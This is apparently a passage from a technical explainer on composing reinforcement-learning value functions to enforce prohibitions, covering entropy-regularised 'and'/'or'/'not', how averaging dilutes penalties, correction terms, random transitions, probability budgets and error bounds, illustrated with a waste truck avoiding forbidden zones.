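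This check takes little extra computation, because negation already requires the empty task's value function. With learned values, the differences would not be exactly 0 or 2.1, but a threshold of 1.05, halfway between them, would tolerate moderate errors. If the agent stores each task as a set of wanted destinations, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof propose, it can detect an outright contradiction more simply by checking whether the intersection is empty.

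The comparison does not work for route prohibitions. In the trap, the plant is a permitted destination, and the prohibitions conflict only over how the truck gets there. In such cases, the designer has to use the shared-action test or a safety value function for the combined constraint.

### Deciding which prohibition to break

An agent that detects a conflict must still choose an action. With ordinary value functions, the sizes of the penalties determine that choice implicitly. If entering C carries a penalty of 100 and entering D one of 200, the minimum at the fork is −102 for the branch through C and −202 for the branch through D, so the truck enters C. The designer might want this choice, but the truck doesn't report that it has broken a prohibition. The difference in penalties also doesn't stop the truck from going through the door.

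Yu and colleagues make the decision explicit in the training objective. From states in the safe set, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the constraint. From states outside it, where a violation is inevitable, the agent ignores the reward and minimises the worst violation. Li and colleagues do the same when an adversary disturbs the system. If several requirements share one margin, the agent reduces whichever violation is largest, so the designer has to choose units that make, for example, being a metre too close comparable to being a metre per second too fast.

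Research on norms, which include obligations as well as prohibitions, treats conflict as something the agent should reason about. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues that conflicts are common in everyday life and that an agent needs to know which norms apply and why breaking one of them was right. It criticises reward-based methods because their policies do not represent the norms explicitly, so the agent can't identify the alternatives. Its method represents the norms as temporal logic formulas within a Markov decision process.

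Another approach is to change the set of norms before the agent acts. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) selects norms to keep, modify or remove, to retain the most important and relevant ones without conflict. With the four rooms, this would mean lifting at least one of the four prohibitions. If only one were lifted, the agent would lose the guarantee for that room but keep it for the other three, and the user could see which prohibition no longer applied.

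Such methods first have to recognise the conflict. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, in which the two norms concern the same behaviour, one norm's behaviour includes the other's, or the two behaviours partly overlap. An obligation to help your sister and a prohibition on helping her cook conflict in the second way. In all three kinds, the norms must evaluate some behaviour inconsistently, as when one requires it and the other forbids it. "Stop in a top room" and "do not stop in a top room" conflict in this sense, but "never enter C" and "never enter D" do not, because both are prohibitions and the truck can obey both by taking the detour. They clash only at the fork, so finding the conflict requires a map of the roads as well as the wording of the norms.

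## Entropy-regularised composition and what averaging does to a prohibition

The truck has so far followed a greedy policy, but much of the early work on composing value functions concerned agents that choose actions at random but favour the better ones. For these agents, "or" is exact under conditions close to those of the Boolean task algebra, while "and" usually means averaging the value functions. Averaging has worked well for compatible goals, but it weakens a prohibition whenever the designer adds another task, even an unrelated one.

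### A charge for departing from a reference policy

In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a reference policy π₀ and charges the agent for departing from it. In each state, a policy π earns on average

E[r(s, a)] − τ · KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The temperature τ scales this penalty. The reference policy is often uniform, giving all actions the same probability, and the penalty then acts as a reward for randomness. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that this is useful in practice because the agent explores more widely while giving up on clearly bad actions, and keeps using all of the actions that look equally good.

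The soft value function includes the charge for all later choices:

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]
- V(s) = τ · log Σ over a of π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

V(s) replaces the highest action value in the ordinary equation. It lies between the highest action value and the average under the reference policy, and approaches the highest as the temperature τ falls to zero. The best policy gives each action the probability π₀(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). With a uniform reference policy, this probability is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

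The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every action keeps some probability. *Will it Blend?* shows this with one state and two actions that each give a reward of −1, where "right" ends the episode and "left" has no effect. At temperature 1, always going right is worth −1.69, which includes a penalty of 0.69 for never going left. The best policy is worth −1.49 and goes left 18% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it goes left about twice in 100,000 choices.

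The same thing happens to a prohibition on a destination. Suppose an agent is one action away from both a wanted and an unwanted destination, and stopping at them earns 2 and −0.1 respectively, as in the Boolean task algebra. At temperature 1, the agent stops at the unwanted destination 11% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the probability is below one in a billion.

### Why "or" is exact

The exact result for "or" goes back to Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009). In this model, the controller sets the probabilities of the next states directly instead of choosing among actions, and it incurs a penalty for departing from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system moves when left alone. Todorov showed that the exponentiated values then obey a linear equation, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. In one example, Todorov combined the controllers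 for moving a simulated hand to each of two targets. The combined controller takes the hand to one target or the other, depending on where it starts, and can switch targets if something pushes the hand on the way.

Todorov's method requires knowing the passive dynamics in advance. *Will it Blend?* and its longer version, *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2019), extended the result to agents that learn from experience. Nangue Tasse and colleagues later built on this work and that of Haarnoja and colleagues, adding "not" to form the Boolean task algebra.

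The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, that later rewards are not discounted, and that the tasks differ only in their rewards at absorbing states. Let Z(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Putting the equation for V into the one for Q and taking the exponential gives

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) · Σ over a′ of π₀(a′|s′) · Z(s′, a′).

This equation is linear in Z, and outside the absorbing states it is the same for every task. If Z₁ and Z₂ satisfy it, so does w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ for any fixed weights. At an absorbing state, the value of each task is simply its reward. The designer can therefore define the combined task by the reward

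r = τ · log( w₁ · exp(r₁/τ) + w₂ · exp(r₂/τ) )

at these states. The weighted sum is then correct there, and the linear equation carries it back to every other state. Since the equation has only one bounded solution, the composed function

Q = τ · log( w₁ · exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ · exp(Q₂/τ) )

is exact. Both of the other assumptions are needed. With random transitions, an average over next states appears inside the exponential, and with discounting, the sum is raised to the power γ. Neither equation is linear.

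This "or" is softer than the maximum. With equal weights of one half and temperature 1, a destination with a reward of 2 in one task and −0.1 in the other has a reward of 1.42 in the combination, while a destination with a reward of 2 in both tasks keeps it. At temperature 0.1, the 1.42 rises to 1.93, and as the temperature approaches zero, the combination becomes the ordinary maximum and the weights stop mattering. Van Niekerk and colleagues used the weights to set priorities in a video game at temperature 1. As they moved the weight from "collect the purple circle" to "collect the beige square", the mix of objects the agent collected changed accordingly.

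Adamczyk and colleagues later proved that the weights need not add up to 1. This makes little difference to behaviour. For example, doubling both weights adds 0.69τ to the reward at every destination and to every value, but doesn't change the action probabilities.

"Or" is the least useful operation for prohibitions, since an agent that must avoid C or avoid D may still enter both at different times. The linear equation does not give an exact "and", even if the agent has also learned the universal and empty tasks. Let H and L be the exponentiated high and low stopping rewards, and group the destinations by whether the stopping reward is high in both tasks, only A, only B, or neither. In any weighted sum of the exponentiated values for A, B, and the universal and empty tasks, the values for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as those for "only A" and "only B". "And" requires H for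 "both" and L for the other three groups, so H + L would have to equal L + L, which is impossible because H is greater than L.

The theorem of van Niekerk and colleagues also can't express "not", because its weights can't be negative. If the designer allows subtraction and the agent knows the universal and empty tasks, Z_universal + Z_empty − Z_A has the right value at every destination, and so everywhere. But this is exact only in theory, because the subtraction leaves a very small number at forbidden destinations. If a forbidden destination pays −10 and a permitted one 2, then L is 0.000045 and H is 7.4. A 1% error in one of the larger terms is over 1,600 times as large as the number that marks the destination as forbidden. The result can also be negative, which leaves the value undefined because a negative number has no logarithm. Todorov found such undefined regions when approximating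 solutions with a limited number of components.

### "And" by averaging

Haarnoja and colleagues define "and" as a task whose reward is the average of the separate tasks' rewards, whereas the Boolean task algebra uses the lowest. They estimate the combined task's value function by averaging the separate soft value functions. For two tasks with policies π₁ and π₂, the resulting policy is proportional to √(π₁ · π₂), so an action needs a reasonable probability under both policies to be likely under the combined one.

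They proved that this average is never too low. The reason is visible in a single state. With temperature 1, the soft value of the averaged action values is

log Σ π₀ · exp((Q₁ + Q₂)/2) = (V₁ + V₂)/2 + log Σ √(π₁ · π₂),

where both sums run over the actions. The last term is zero if the two policies are identical and negative otherwise. Averaging Q₁ and Q₂ leaves it out at every later state, so the average is too high wherever the policies will disagree. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call the method "compositional optimism" for this reason.

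The missing term is minus one half of the Rényi divergence of order ½, another measure of how far apart two policies are. Haarnoja and colleagues use it to bound the error from below as well:

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − C ≤ Q ≤ (Q₁ + Q₂)/2,

where C satisfies

C(s, a) = γ · E[ ½ · D(π₁, π₂) + max over a′ of C(s′, a′) ]

and the divergence D is taken at the next state s′. C is thus the value function of an imaginary agent that seeks out the states where the two policies disagree most. (The main text of the paper omits the factor ½ that its appendix derives, which makes the bound looser but not wrong.) A further theorem limits how much reward the agent loses by following the averaged policy. The authors expect that bound to be quite loose, but it does shrink as the policies become more alike.

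Two prohibitions conflict when obeying one means violating the other, as at the fork behind the one-way door, where one branch crosses C and the other crosses D. With temperature 1 and a uniform reference policy, going through the door has a value of −3.69 under each prohibition. This is slightly below the greedy truck's −3 because of the penalty for departing from the reference policy at the fork. The average is also −3.69, compared with −8 for the detour, so the truck goes through the door 98.7% of the time. It then enters C or D with equal probability, whereas under either prohibition alone it would almost never enter the forbidden zone.

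Under the averaged rewards, the true value of the door is −53, so the estimate is too high by 49.3, which is exactly ½ · D at the fork. Lowering the temperature raises the error towards 50 and makes the truck choose the door even more reliably.

Haarnoja and colleagues conclude from their bound that random policies are better suited to composition. Random policies overlap, whereas the divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite unless they are identical. This overlap is a drawback for prohibitions because part of it is the probability that each policy gives to actions it should avoid. Increasing the overlap to tighten the bound therefore also weakens each prohibition.

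### A robot arm and an obstacle

Haarnoja and colleagues tested averaging on a Sawyer, a real robot arm with seven joints. They trained one policy to press a Lego block onto another. Training took less than two hours, and the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without an obstacle. They trained another policy to avoid a fixed obstacle, a tower of Lego blocks. They then put the tower in the way and ran the two policies and their combination ten times each.

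| Policy | Blocks stacked | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 0 of 10 | Brought the block close to the target |
| Stacking | 3 of 10 | Hit it every time |
| Average of the two | 10 of 10 | Avoided it every time |

The combined policy did something neither separate policy could do, on a physical robot and without new training runs on it. However, the test provides limited evidence about prohibitions. Ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 26%. The test also combined only one prohibition with one goal, and the avoidance policy had been rewarded for moving towards the target block as well as for avoiding the obstacle. The two policies therefore agreed on most of the movement, and the bound predicts a small error when policies agree.

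The same holds for their simulated test, in which an arm pushed a cylinder across a table. One policy pushed it to a given left-to-right position regardless of its front-to-back position, and the other did the reverse. For the three combined targets, the averaged policies left the cylinder a mean of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from the goal, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on those targets.

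Van Niekerk and colleagues averaged the ordinary value functions for "collect blue objects" and "collect squares" in their video game. The agent usually did well at collecting the blue square, but it behaved suboptimally near beige squares. A beige square satisfies one of the two tasks, so averaging gives it half the credit.

### Learning the correction

Hunt and colleagues showed that the agent can learn the error and subtract it. For a task that gives weight b to the first reward and 1 − b to the second, the exact soft value function is

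Q = b · Q₁ + (1 − b) · Q₂ − C_b,

where C_b is the solution of

C_b(s, a) = −τγ · E[ log Σ over a′ of π₁(a′|s′)^b · π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/τ) ].

The bound of Haarnoja and colleagues assumes the worst later actions, while this equation weights each later action by how likely the corrected agent is to take it. At the one-way door, the correction is 49.3, which lowers the door's value to −53, so the truck takes the detour.

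The agent can learn the correction from its experience of the separate tasks, so it doesn't have to try out the combination. But it still has to train another function for each pair of policies. Hunt and colleagues say the correction becomes much harder to estimate for more than two tasks, which limits its use for a truck with ten prohibitions. They also tried learning the correction only for equal weights and scaling it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights b. This worked almost as well in most of their tests, but not in the simplest one, where a point moves on a plane.

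Hunt and colleagues' main tests used pairs of tasks that look compatible at first but turn out not to be. One place gives a reward of 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives 0.75 in both. When the tasks are weighted equally, the third place is best, with an average reward of 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. However, each task's own policy heads for that task's best place, and these two places lie in roughly the same direction. When the agent was a point, the averaged policy also went that way and missed the shared reward, while the corrected policy found it. The corrected policy also did better than averaging with a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". The tests measured total reward and included no prohibitions.

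They also compared averaging with a more pessimistic method, generalised policy improvement. For every action, the agent calculates what each old policy would earn in the new task and uses the highest figure. At the start of the truck's journey, both old policies would cross a zone after the door, so the method values the door at about −54 and the truck takes the detour. But the agent must observe the rewards of all tasks while it trains on each one. The resulting policy is also guaranteed only to do at least as well in the new task as the best old policy, which is of little help if every old policy breaks one of the prohibitions.

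Even with the correction, the rewards are still averaged. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to any function of the rewards, including the minimum. The agent first applies the function to the learned values and derives a policy from the result. It then solves an additional task that uses this policy as its reference and has rewards based on the discrepancy between the composed values and the true rewards. Adding this task's value function to the composed values gives the exact answer. With the minimum, the door gets its true value of −103. In a small maze, where the agent had to combine "reach the left wall" and "reach the bottom wall" with "or", the correction converged much faster than learning the combined task from scratch. The exact "and" is therefore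 available for soft values too, but each combination requires solving another reinforcement learning problem.

### How averaging dilutes a prohibition

Averaging can break a prohibition even when the average is exactly right. Suppose the truck has two actions, the temperature is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. A prohibition scores the forbidden action −10 and the other 0. The truck then takes the forbidden action with probability

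exp(−10) / (1 + exp(−10)) = 0.0045%.

The designer now adds a prohibition on a zone in another part of town, which is irrelevant to this choice, so both actions score 0 under it. The average for the forbidden action is −5, and its probability rises to 0.67%, about 147 times as high as before. With four irrelevant prohibitions, the average is −2 and the probability is 12%. As their number grows, the probability approaches 50%, which is what it would be with no prohibition.

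These risks add up over a journey. A truck that faces the choice 100 times per journey takes the forbidden action at least once on 0.45% of journeys under the single prohibition, and on 49% after averaging with one indifferent prohibition.

If the episode ends after this choice, no later disagreement is possible, so the error C in the bound is zero and the averaged policy is the best one for the averaged reward. Violations still increase because averaging the rewards cuts the penalty from 10 to 5, and the bound measures only how close the agent comes to the best policy for the task with the smaller penalty.

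The designer could instead sum the value functions or take their minimum for each action. In the table, one prohibition's value function again assigns −10 to the forbidden action and 0 to the permitted one. The percentages are the probability that the combined policy takes the forbidden action.

| Combined with | Average | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indifferent prohibition | 0.67% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
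| Four indifferent prohibitions | 12% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| A second copy of the same prohibition | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% | 0.0045% |
| Five tasks that each score the forbidden action 0 and the permitted one −3 | 70% | 99% | 0.09% |

When the value functions are summed, indifferent prohibitions no longer dilute the penalty. For a single choice, summing n value functions is the same as averaging them and dividing the temperature by n. But the other tasks' values can then outweigh the penalty. In the last row, each of the five tasks gives the forbidden action only a slightly higher value, but these differences add up to 15, against a penalty of 10.

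The minimum preserves the guarantee best, though not fully, because a low value from one task can't be offset by neutral or high values from the others. In the last row, the permitted action also has a lower value than before, and the probability of the forbidden one rises about twentyfold. Over several steps, the minimum still overestimates values, so the truck goes through the one-way door just as often as it does under the average.

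Adamczyk and colleagues, whose bounds for ordinary "and" and "not" appeared earlier, proved the same inequalities for soft values, again with random transitions and any rewards. For "and" and "or", the penalty for departing from the reference policy depends only on the agent's policy and is the same in every task, so it does not affect the comparison. For "not", the agent could follow the reference policy without penalty and earn the negative of what that policy earns in the original task. The reference policy earns at most Q there, so the true value is again at least −Q.

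They also list an upper bound for sums, but it does not hold in general. Suppose two tasks contain the same prohibition, and the truck is about to enter a state where both tasks score one action −10 and the other 0. Each soft value function gives this state a value of −0.69, so their sum is −1.39, but the true value for the summed rewards is higher, at −0.69. Adding the value functions double-counts the regularisation penalty for choosing the safe action.

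### What remains when every action keeps some probability

An action with a score of minus infinity has a probability of exactly zero. Averaging, summing or taking the minimum of its scores still gives minus infinity, since no finite number can offset it. Only "or" can give the action a positive probability, because it takes a weighted sum of the exponentiated scores, and a weighted sum of zero and a positive number is positive.

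An agent can't learn such a score from finite rewards, so the designer has to supply it, for instance by choosing a reference policy that never takes the action. In Todorov's model, the controller likewise can't use a transition that the passive dynamics rule out. But the tasks share one reference policy, so the exclusion would apply to all of them, including trips to collect waste in residential streets.

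The trap remains even if each prohibition gives its own branch at the fork a score of minus infinity. Each prohibition still leaves the other branch open, so the door keeps its value of −3.69 in both tasks. The truck goes through the door and reaches the fork, where every action has a combined probability of zero and the formula no longer defines a policy. Hunt and colleagues' correction would reveal this in advance. The two policies share no action at the fork, so their divergence is infinite and the corrected value of the door is also minus infinity.

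With finite scores, a soft policy can't guarantee that the truck never stops in F or that it never enters F, even before anything is combined. If some sequence of available actions leads to a forbidden state, the policy follows it with positive probability. The minimum-violation guarantee fails for the same reason, since the truck will occasionally cross two zones where it could have crossed one. The exception is when the truck starts in a state from which it can't reach any forbidden state.

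A designer can still bound the probability of a violation and the expected cost. Suppose the truck makes T choices between two actions at temperature τ, and the forbidden action scores at least g below the permitted one each time. The probability that the truck ever takes the forbidden action is then at most T · exp(−g/τ), and so is the expected number of times it does. For 100 choices at temperature 1, a gap of 9.2 is enough for a limit of 1%. Averaging with one indifferent prohibition doubles the required gap to 18.4, and averaging with four raises it to 46. A designer who knows how many prohibitions the truck may have to combine can allow for the larger gap before training, or lower the temperature by the same factor. If the temperature is lowered, the agent should also train at the lower temperature, because the learned values include the charge for later choices.

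After training, the agent could also act greedily, always taking the action with the highest soft value instead of choosing at random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues give some support for this by proving that, above a certain penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as under a strict prohibition. In the dilution example, the greedy truck would never take the forbidden action, however many indifferent prohibitions the designer added, because a small negative average is still below zero. But the proof applies to an agent trained with the penalty in its reward, and averaging can reverse the order of the actions. In the last row of the table, the forbidden action has the higher average, so the greedy truck would take it every time.

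## Random transitions and errors in learned values

A truck that always takes the action with the highest learned value can still enter a forbidden zone if the road is icy or if it learned the wrong values from too few trips. The exact results for the Boolean task algebra assume deterministic transitions and perfectly learned value functions, and few real applications meet either assumption. When transitions are random, an action can lead to several places, and many prohibitions become limits on the probability of a violation, which combine differently from strict prohibitions. Errors in learned values harm "not" more than "and" or "or".

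### When one action can end in several places

Suppose an agent may stop in X or Y but not in Z. One action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and another leads to X 80% and to Z 20% of the time. Stopping in X or Y gives a reward of 1, and stopping in Z gives 0. The extended value function gives −1 for ending anywhere except the intended destination.

| Action | Value towards X | Value towards Y | Value towards Z | Highest | True value |
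|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y, 50% each | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| X 80%, Z 20% | 0.6 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The agent chooses the action with the highest value over all destinations, so it ends in Z one time in five, although the other action would never take it there. This happens because the value for reaching X includes the same penalty for ending in Y as for ending in Z. Raising the penalty from −1 to −10 doesn't help, because the highest value is then −1.2 for the action that can end in Z and −4.5 for the safe one. The agent makes the same mistake when it trains directly on "not Z", so the guarantee fails even when no values are combined.

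Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved how bad this can get. Their example has one starting state and one action for every non-empty set of destinations. The action for a set of k destinations leads to each of them with probability 1/k and costs 0.5/k². (The paper's definition omits the minus sign, but its calculation includes it.) Stopping gives 1 in a wanted destination and 0 in any other. With two destinations, the values are:

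| Wanted destinations | Go to X | Go to Y | X or Y at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| Only Y | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Each row has a different best action. The same is true for any number of destinations, because an action for a larger set may lead to an unwanted destination, while an action for a smaller set earns less reward. An environment with |G| destinations can therefore need 2^|G| − 1 different actions, which is 65,535 for 16 destinations. In a deterministic world, two value functions are enough for all of these tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that with random transitions, a method that takes a maximum or weighted average over a set of value functions cannot always be optimal if the set grows only polynomially with the number of destinations.

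This is a worst case, and they note exceptions. The example also needs as many actions as there are sets. A truck with five actions can have at most five different best actions on any one square, but the number of routes over many squares can still be very large.

Random transitions cause less error if the agent can only stop on purpose. In the grid worlds, the agent may slip when it moves but not when it chooses "stay", so an agent heading for g never has to stop anywhere else. The value of g is still C(s, g, a) + r_M(g), where C is now the average total reward collected on the way to g. "And", "or" and "not" therefore remain exact for each destination. Errors can arise when the agent takes the highest value over destinations, because each value assumes that the agent commits to one destination. An agent halfway between two permitted rooms could do better by letting its slips decide which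 one it goes to. The composed values can therefore be too low in this setting, but never too high.

Slips also make trips longer, which weakens a destination prohibition. With the earlier rewards, the agent stops in a forbidden room once a permitted one takes more than 21 extra steps on average. If half of all moves go in one of the three wrong directions, chosen at random, the agent advances on open ground by an average of only a third of a square per step, so a room seven squares away takes about 21 steps. The designer has to set the difference between the two rewards according to the average trip length instead of the distance.

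For random transitions in general, there is only an approximate guarantee. It comes from *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, and Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, states it in full. Compared with the best policy, the composed policy loses at most

2/(1 − γ) · ((m + n) · Δ + ε),

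where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest stopping rewards and ε is the largest error in the learned values. The number m is 0 if the agent has the right formula for the task and 1 otherwise. The number n is 0 if the task has a single wanted destination and 1 if it has several.

For most prohibitions, this bound gives no information. Suppose stopping gives a reward of 0 or 1, other steps give no reward, and γ is 0.95. If several destinations are permitted, the bound is at least 40, but no policy can lose more than 1. If only one destination is permitted and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.4, which would allow the agent to stop in a forbidden place on 40% of its trips. In a deterministic world, the theorem guarantees that the composed values are within ε of the true ones, provided the formula is right.

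### Combining limits on probability

On an icy road, the truck often has no action that is certain to keep it out of a forbidden zone, so the designer may limit the probability of entering each zone instead. Suppose the limit is 5% for each of two zones, C and D, and the truck has two actions. Under action a, the truck may slide into either zone but never both, while under action b it may slide into a place where the two zones overlap.

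| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering C | 5% | 6% |
| Probability of entering D | 5% | 6% |
| Probability of entering at least one | 10% | 6% |
| Average number of zones entered | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The truck picks a if it compares the actions by the larger of their two risks, or if it takes the minimum of the two value functions. With a penalty of 100 for entering a zone, a has the value −5 in both tasks and b has the value −6. Action a stays within both limits, so both guarantees still hold, but the truck breaks at least one prohibition on 10% of its trips, compared with 6% for b.

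An agent trained on the combined task would choose b. The combined reward is the lower of the two rewards at each step, so entering the overlap is penalized by 100 only once, and the true values are −10 for a and −6 for b. An exact combination would therefore exceed both limits, while the inexact minimum stays within them. The designer must decide whether to limit each kind of violation separately or the chance of any violation, because the two aims can require different actions.

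The probability of breaking at least one prohibition is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound) and at least the largest of them. Two risks of 5% therefore give a total risk between 5% and 10%, or exactly 9.75% if the violations are independent. The union bound doesn't require independence, so a designer who wants a total risk of at most 1% for ten prohibitions can set a limit of 0.1% for each.

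However, all the probabilities in the sum must belong to the same policy. Suppose the policy trained to avoid C enters C on 5% of trips and D on 40%, while the policy trained to avoid D does the reverse. Each policy meets its own 5% limit, but the sum of the two limits, 10%, doesn't bound the risk of entering a forbidden zone under either policy. If the truck chose one of them at random for each trip, it would enter each zone on 22.5% of trips. The union bound is useful only once the designer has a single policy that meets every limit. Such a policy may not exist, for the same reason that the truck at the fork couldn't avoid both zones.

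Budgets for expected cost are easier to add up, because a policy's average total cost is exactly the sum of its separate averages, whether or not the violations overlap. If a policy spends on average at most half a time step per trip in C and half a step in D, it spends on average at most one step in the two together, counting a step in the overlap twice. By this measure a is better than b, since it enters an average of 0.10 zones per trip instead of 0.12. But as with probabilities, there may be no policy that meets both budgets, even if each budget is met by some policy.

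### Risks that depend on later actions

A learned risk also depends on what the truck will do next. Suppose a truck passes 100 icy corners, and at each one it can take a shortcut with a 1% risk of sliding into C or a longer road with no risk. If it takes a shortcut, its lowest possible risk from that corner onward is 1%, because it could take the longer road at every later corner. If the truck always takes the shortest road whose lowest possible risk is within a 1% limit, it will therefore take every shortcut. It will then enter C on 63% of its trips if the slides are independent, even though every choice seemed to meet the limit.

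The truck could instead learn the risk under the policy it actually follows, but then learning may never settle. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) shows this with an agent that can go left, towards failure, or right, towards a second state. It moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time and in the other direction 30% of the time. From the second state, it reaches the goal 30% of the time and returns to the start 70% of the time. Every step has a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers to go left, where the episode ends sooner, as long as the probability of failure is at most 85%.

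If the agent's policy is to go right, going left once has an 82% chance of failure. This is within the limit, so the agent switches to always going left. The chance of failure then rises to 89%, which is over the limit, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues developed a learning algorithm that prevents this oscillation, and they warn that in practice the oscillation can look like ordinary training noise.

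A combined policy often takes different later actions than the separate policies do, so a designer has to measure the risks again under the combined policy before applying the union bound.

### Prohibitions that must hold with certainty

If the limit is zero, the last two of the five guarantees become the same, because the average number of violations can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. It uses a function that gives an action the value 0 if some later policy avoids all violations with certainty, and minus infinity otherwise, so even a very unlikely bad outcome rules an action out.

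When transitions are random, an action passes the test for keeping two route prohibitions together only if every state it might lead to lies in both safe sets. For example, if every move beside a prohibited residential street has even a 0.1% chance of sliding the truck into it, and the truck can't avoid moving, all the squares beside that street are outside the safe set.

The agent learns this function by assuming at first that every action is safe. It rules out an action after seeing it cause a violation or lead to a state where it has already ruled out all actions. There is no averaging, so the agent never rules out an action that is in fact safe. Castellano and colleagues proved that the expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe actions is at most

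(L + 1) · (N/ρ) · log(N + 1),

where N is the number of combinations of state and action, ρ is a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability, and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can show its effect. For the six-square town with five actions, a lowest probability of 1% and a delay of two steps, the bound is about 31,000 samples. The proof lets the agent sample any action in any state, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real truck. Since the agent has no model of the environment, it also can't avoid violations while it learns.

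The minimum of two such functions keeps the exclusions from both, but it still doesn't rule out the one-way door.

Castellano and colleagues also allow up to a fixed number of violations per trip, a limit the agent must never exceed. They reduce this to the zero-violation case by adding information to the state, such as the number of violations still allowed. With a limit of two violations, each square then has three versions, for 2, 1 or 0 remaining. Two prohibitions with separate limits of two give nine versions of each square, and ten give 59,049, so this method also requires much more computation as the number of prohibitions grows.

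### How errors pass through the three operations

Suppose every learned value is within ε of the true value. If x and y are true values, their estimates are at most x + ε and y + ε, so the minimum of the estimates is at most min(x, y) + ε. By the same argument, it is at least min(x, y) − ε. The argument also works for the maximum, so combining values with "and" or "or" keeps the error within ε.

Negation adds the estimates for the universal and empty tasks and subtracts the estimate for the original task. If each estimate is off by ε and all three errors shift the result in the same direction, the total error is 3ε. Nangue Tasse proved both bounds.

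Longer formulas don't raise the error limit, provided the agent uses the same universal and empty functions throughout. De Morgan's laws hold for the estimates as well as the true values, so the agent can move every "not" to the front of a single task without changing the result. Each negated task then has an error of at most 3ε, and taking minimums and maximums doesn't increase that error. Negating twice returns the original estimate, because the universal and empty values cancel.

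For a combination of prohibitions such as "not top and not left", the agent may therefore undervalue a permitted option by up to 3ε and overvalue a forbidden one by up to 3ε. It is certain to rank them correctly only if their true values differ by more than 6ε. In the building with four destinations, the permitted room, bottom-right, was worth 1.3 and the best forbidden room, top-left, was worth −0.3. The difference is 1.6, so the error ε must be below about 0.27 to guarantee the correct ranking.

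An error of 0.3 is enough to reverse the order:

| | Universal | Empty | Top | Not top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left, true value | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Top-left, estimate | 2.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Bottom-right, true value | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Bottom-right, estimate | 1.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

If the "left" task has the same errors, the combined values are also 0.6 and 0.4. The agent goes to top-left and breaks both prohibitions, although no learned value is wrong by more than 0.3.

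The limit of 0.27 applies only at the starting point. If errors lead the agent into the top-right room, the bottom-right room may be up to 12 steps away. At that distance, going there is worth 0.8 and stopping immediately is worth −0.1, so the gap is 0.9 and the error must be below 0.15.

Reaching the permitted room requires much more accurate values than avoiding a stop in a forbidden one. The best move towards the permitted room may be worth only 0.1 more than standing still, so the agent is certain to choose it only if the error is below about 0.017. With an error of 0.1, the agent is certain not to stop in a forbidden room but may never reach the permitted one.

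Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof copy the values for each destination from the universal or empty task, which keeps the error at ε. The gap then only has to exceed 2ε, which allows an error of up to 0.8 at the starting point.

Nangue Tasse offers another form of negation for tasks with two stopping rewards. For each value, the agent checks whether the original task's estimate is closer to the universal task's value or the empty task's, and uses the other as the negation. The thesis bounds this method's error by ε, but the proof assumes that the agent correctly identifies which of the two the original value matches. This is certain only if the universal and empty values differ by more than 4ε. In the building they differ by 2.1, so the method works for errors below about 0.52. In the earlier discounted example, they differ by only 0.012 for a destination 100 steps away, so the error would have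 to be below 0.003.

Large penalties can make route prohibitions sensitive to errors too. In the earlier example based on Leahy and colleagues' penalties, the penalty was 3 for crossing an unwanted zone and 2,700 for ending in the wrong place. A neural network error of 0.1% of the largest penalty would be 2.7, almost as much as the penalty for crossing a zone. The network could then easily rank a route through the zone above one that avoids it. Raising all the penalties by the same factor would not help if the error grew with them.

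Adamczyk and colleagues extend their inequalities to learned values with an error of ε. The true value of "and" is then at most the minimum of the estimates plus ε, so the estimates can show that an action is bad but not that it is good.

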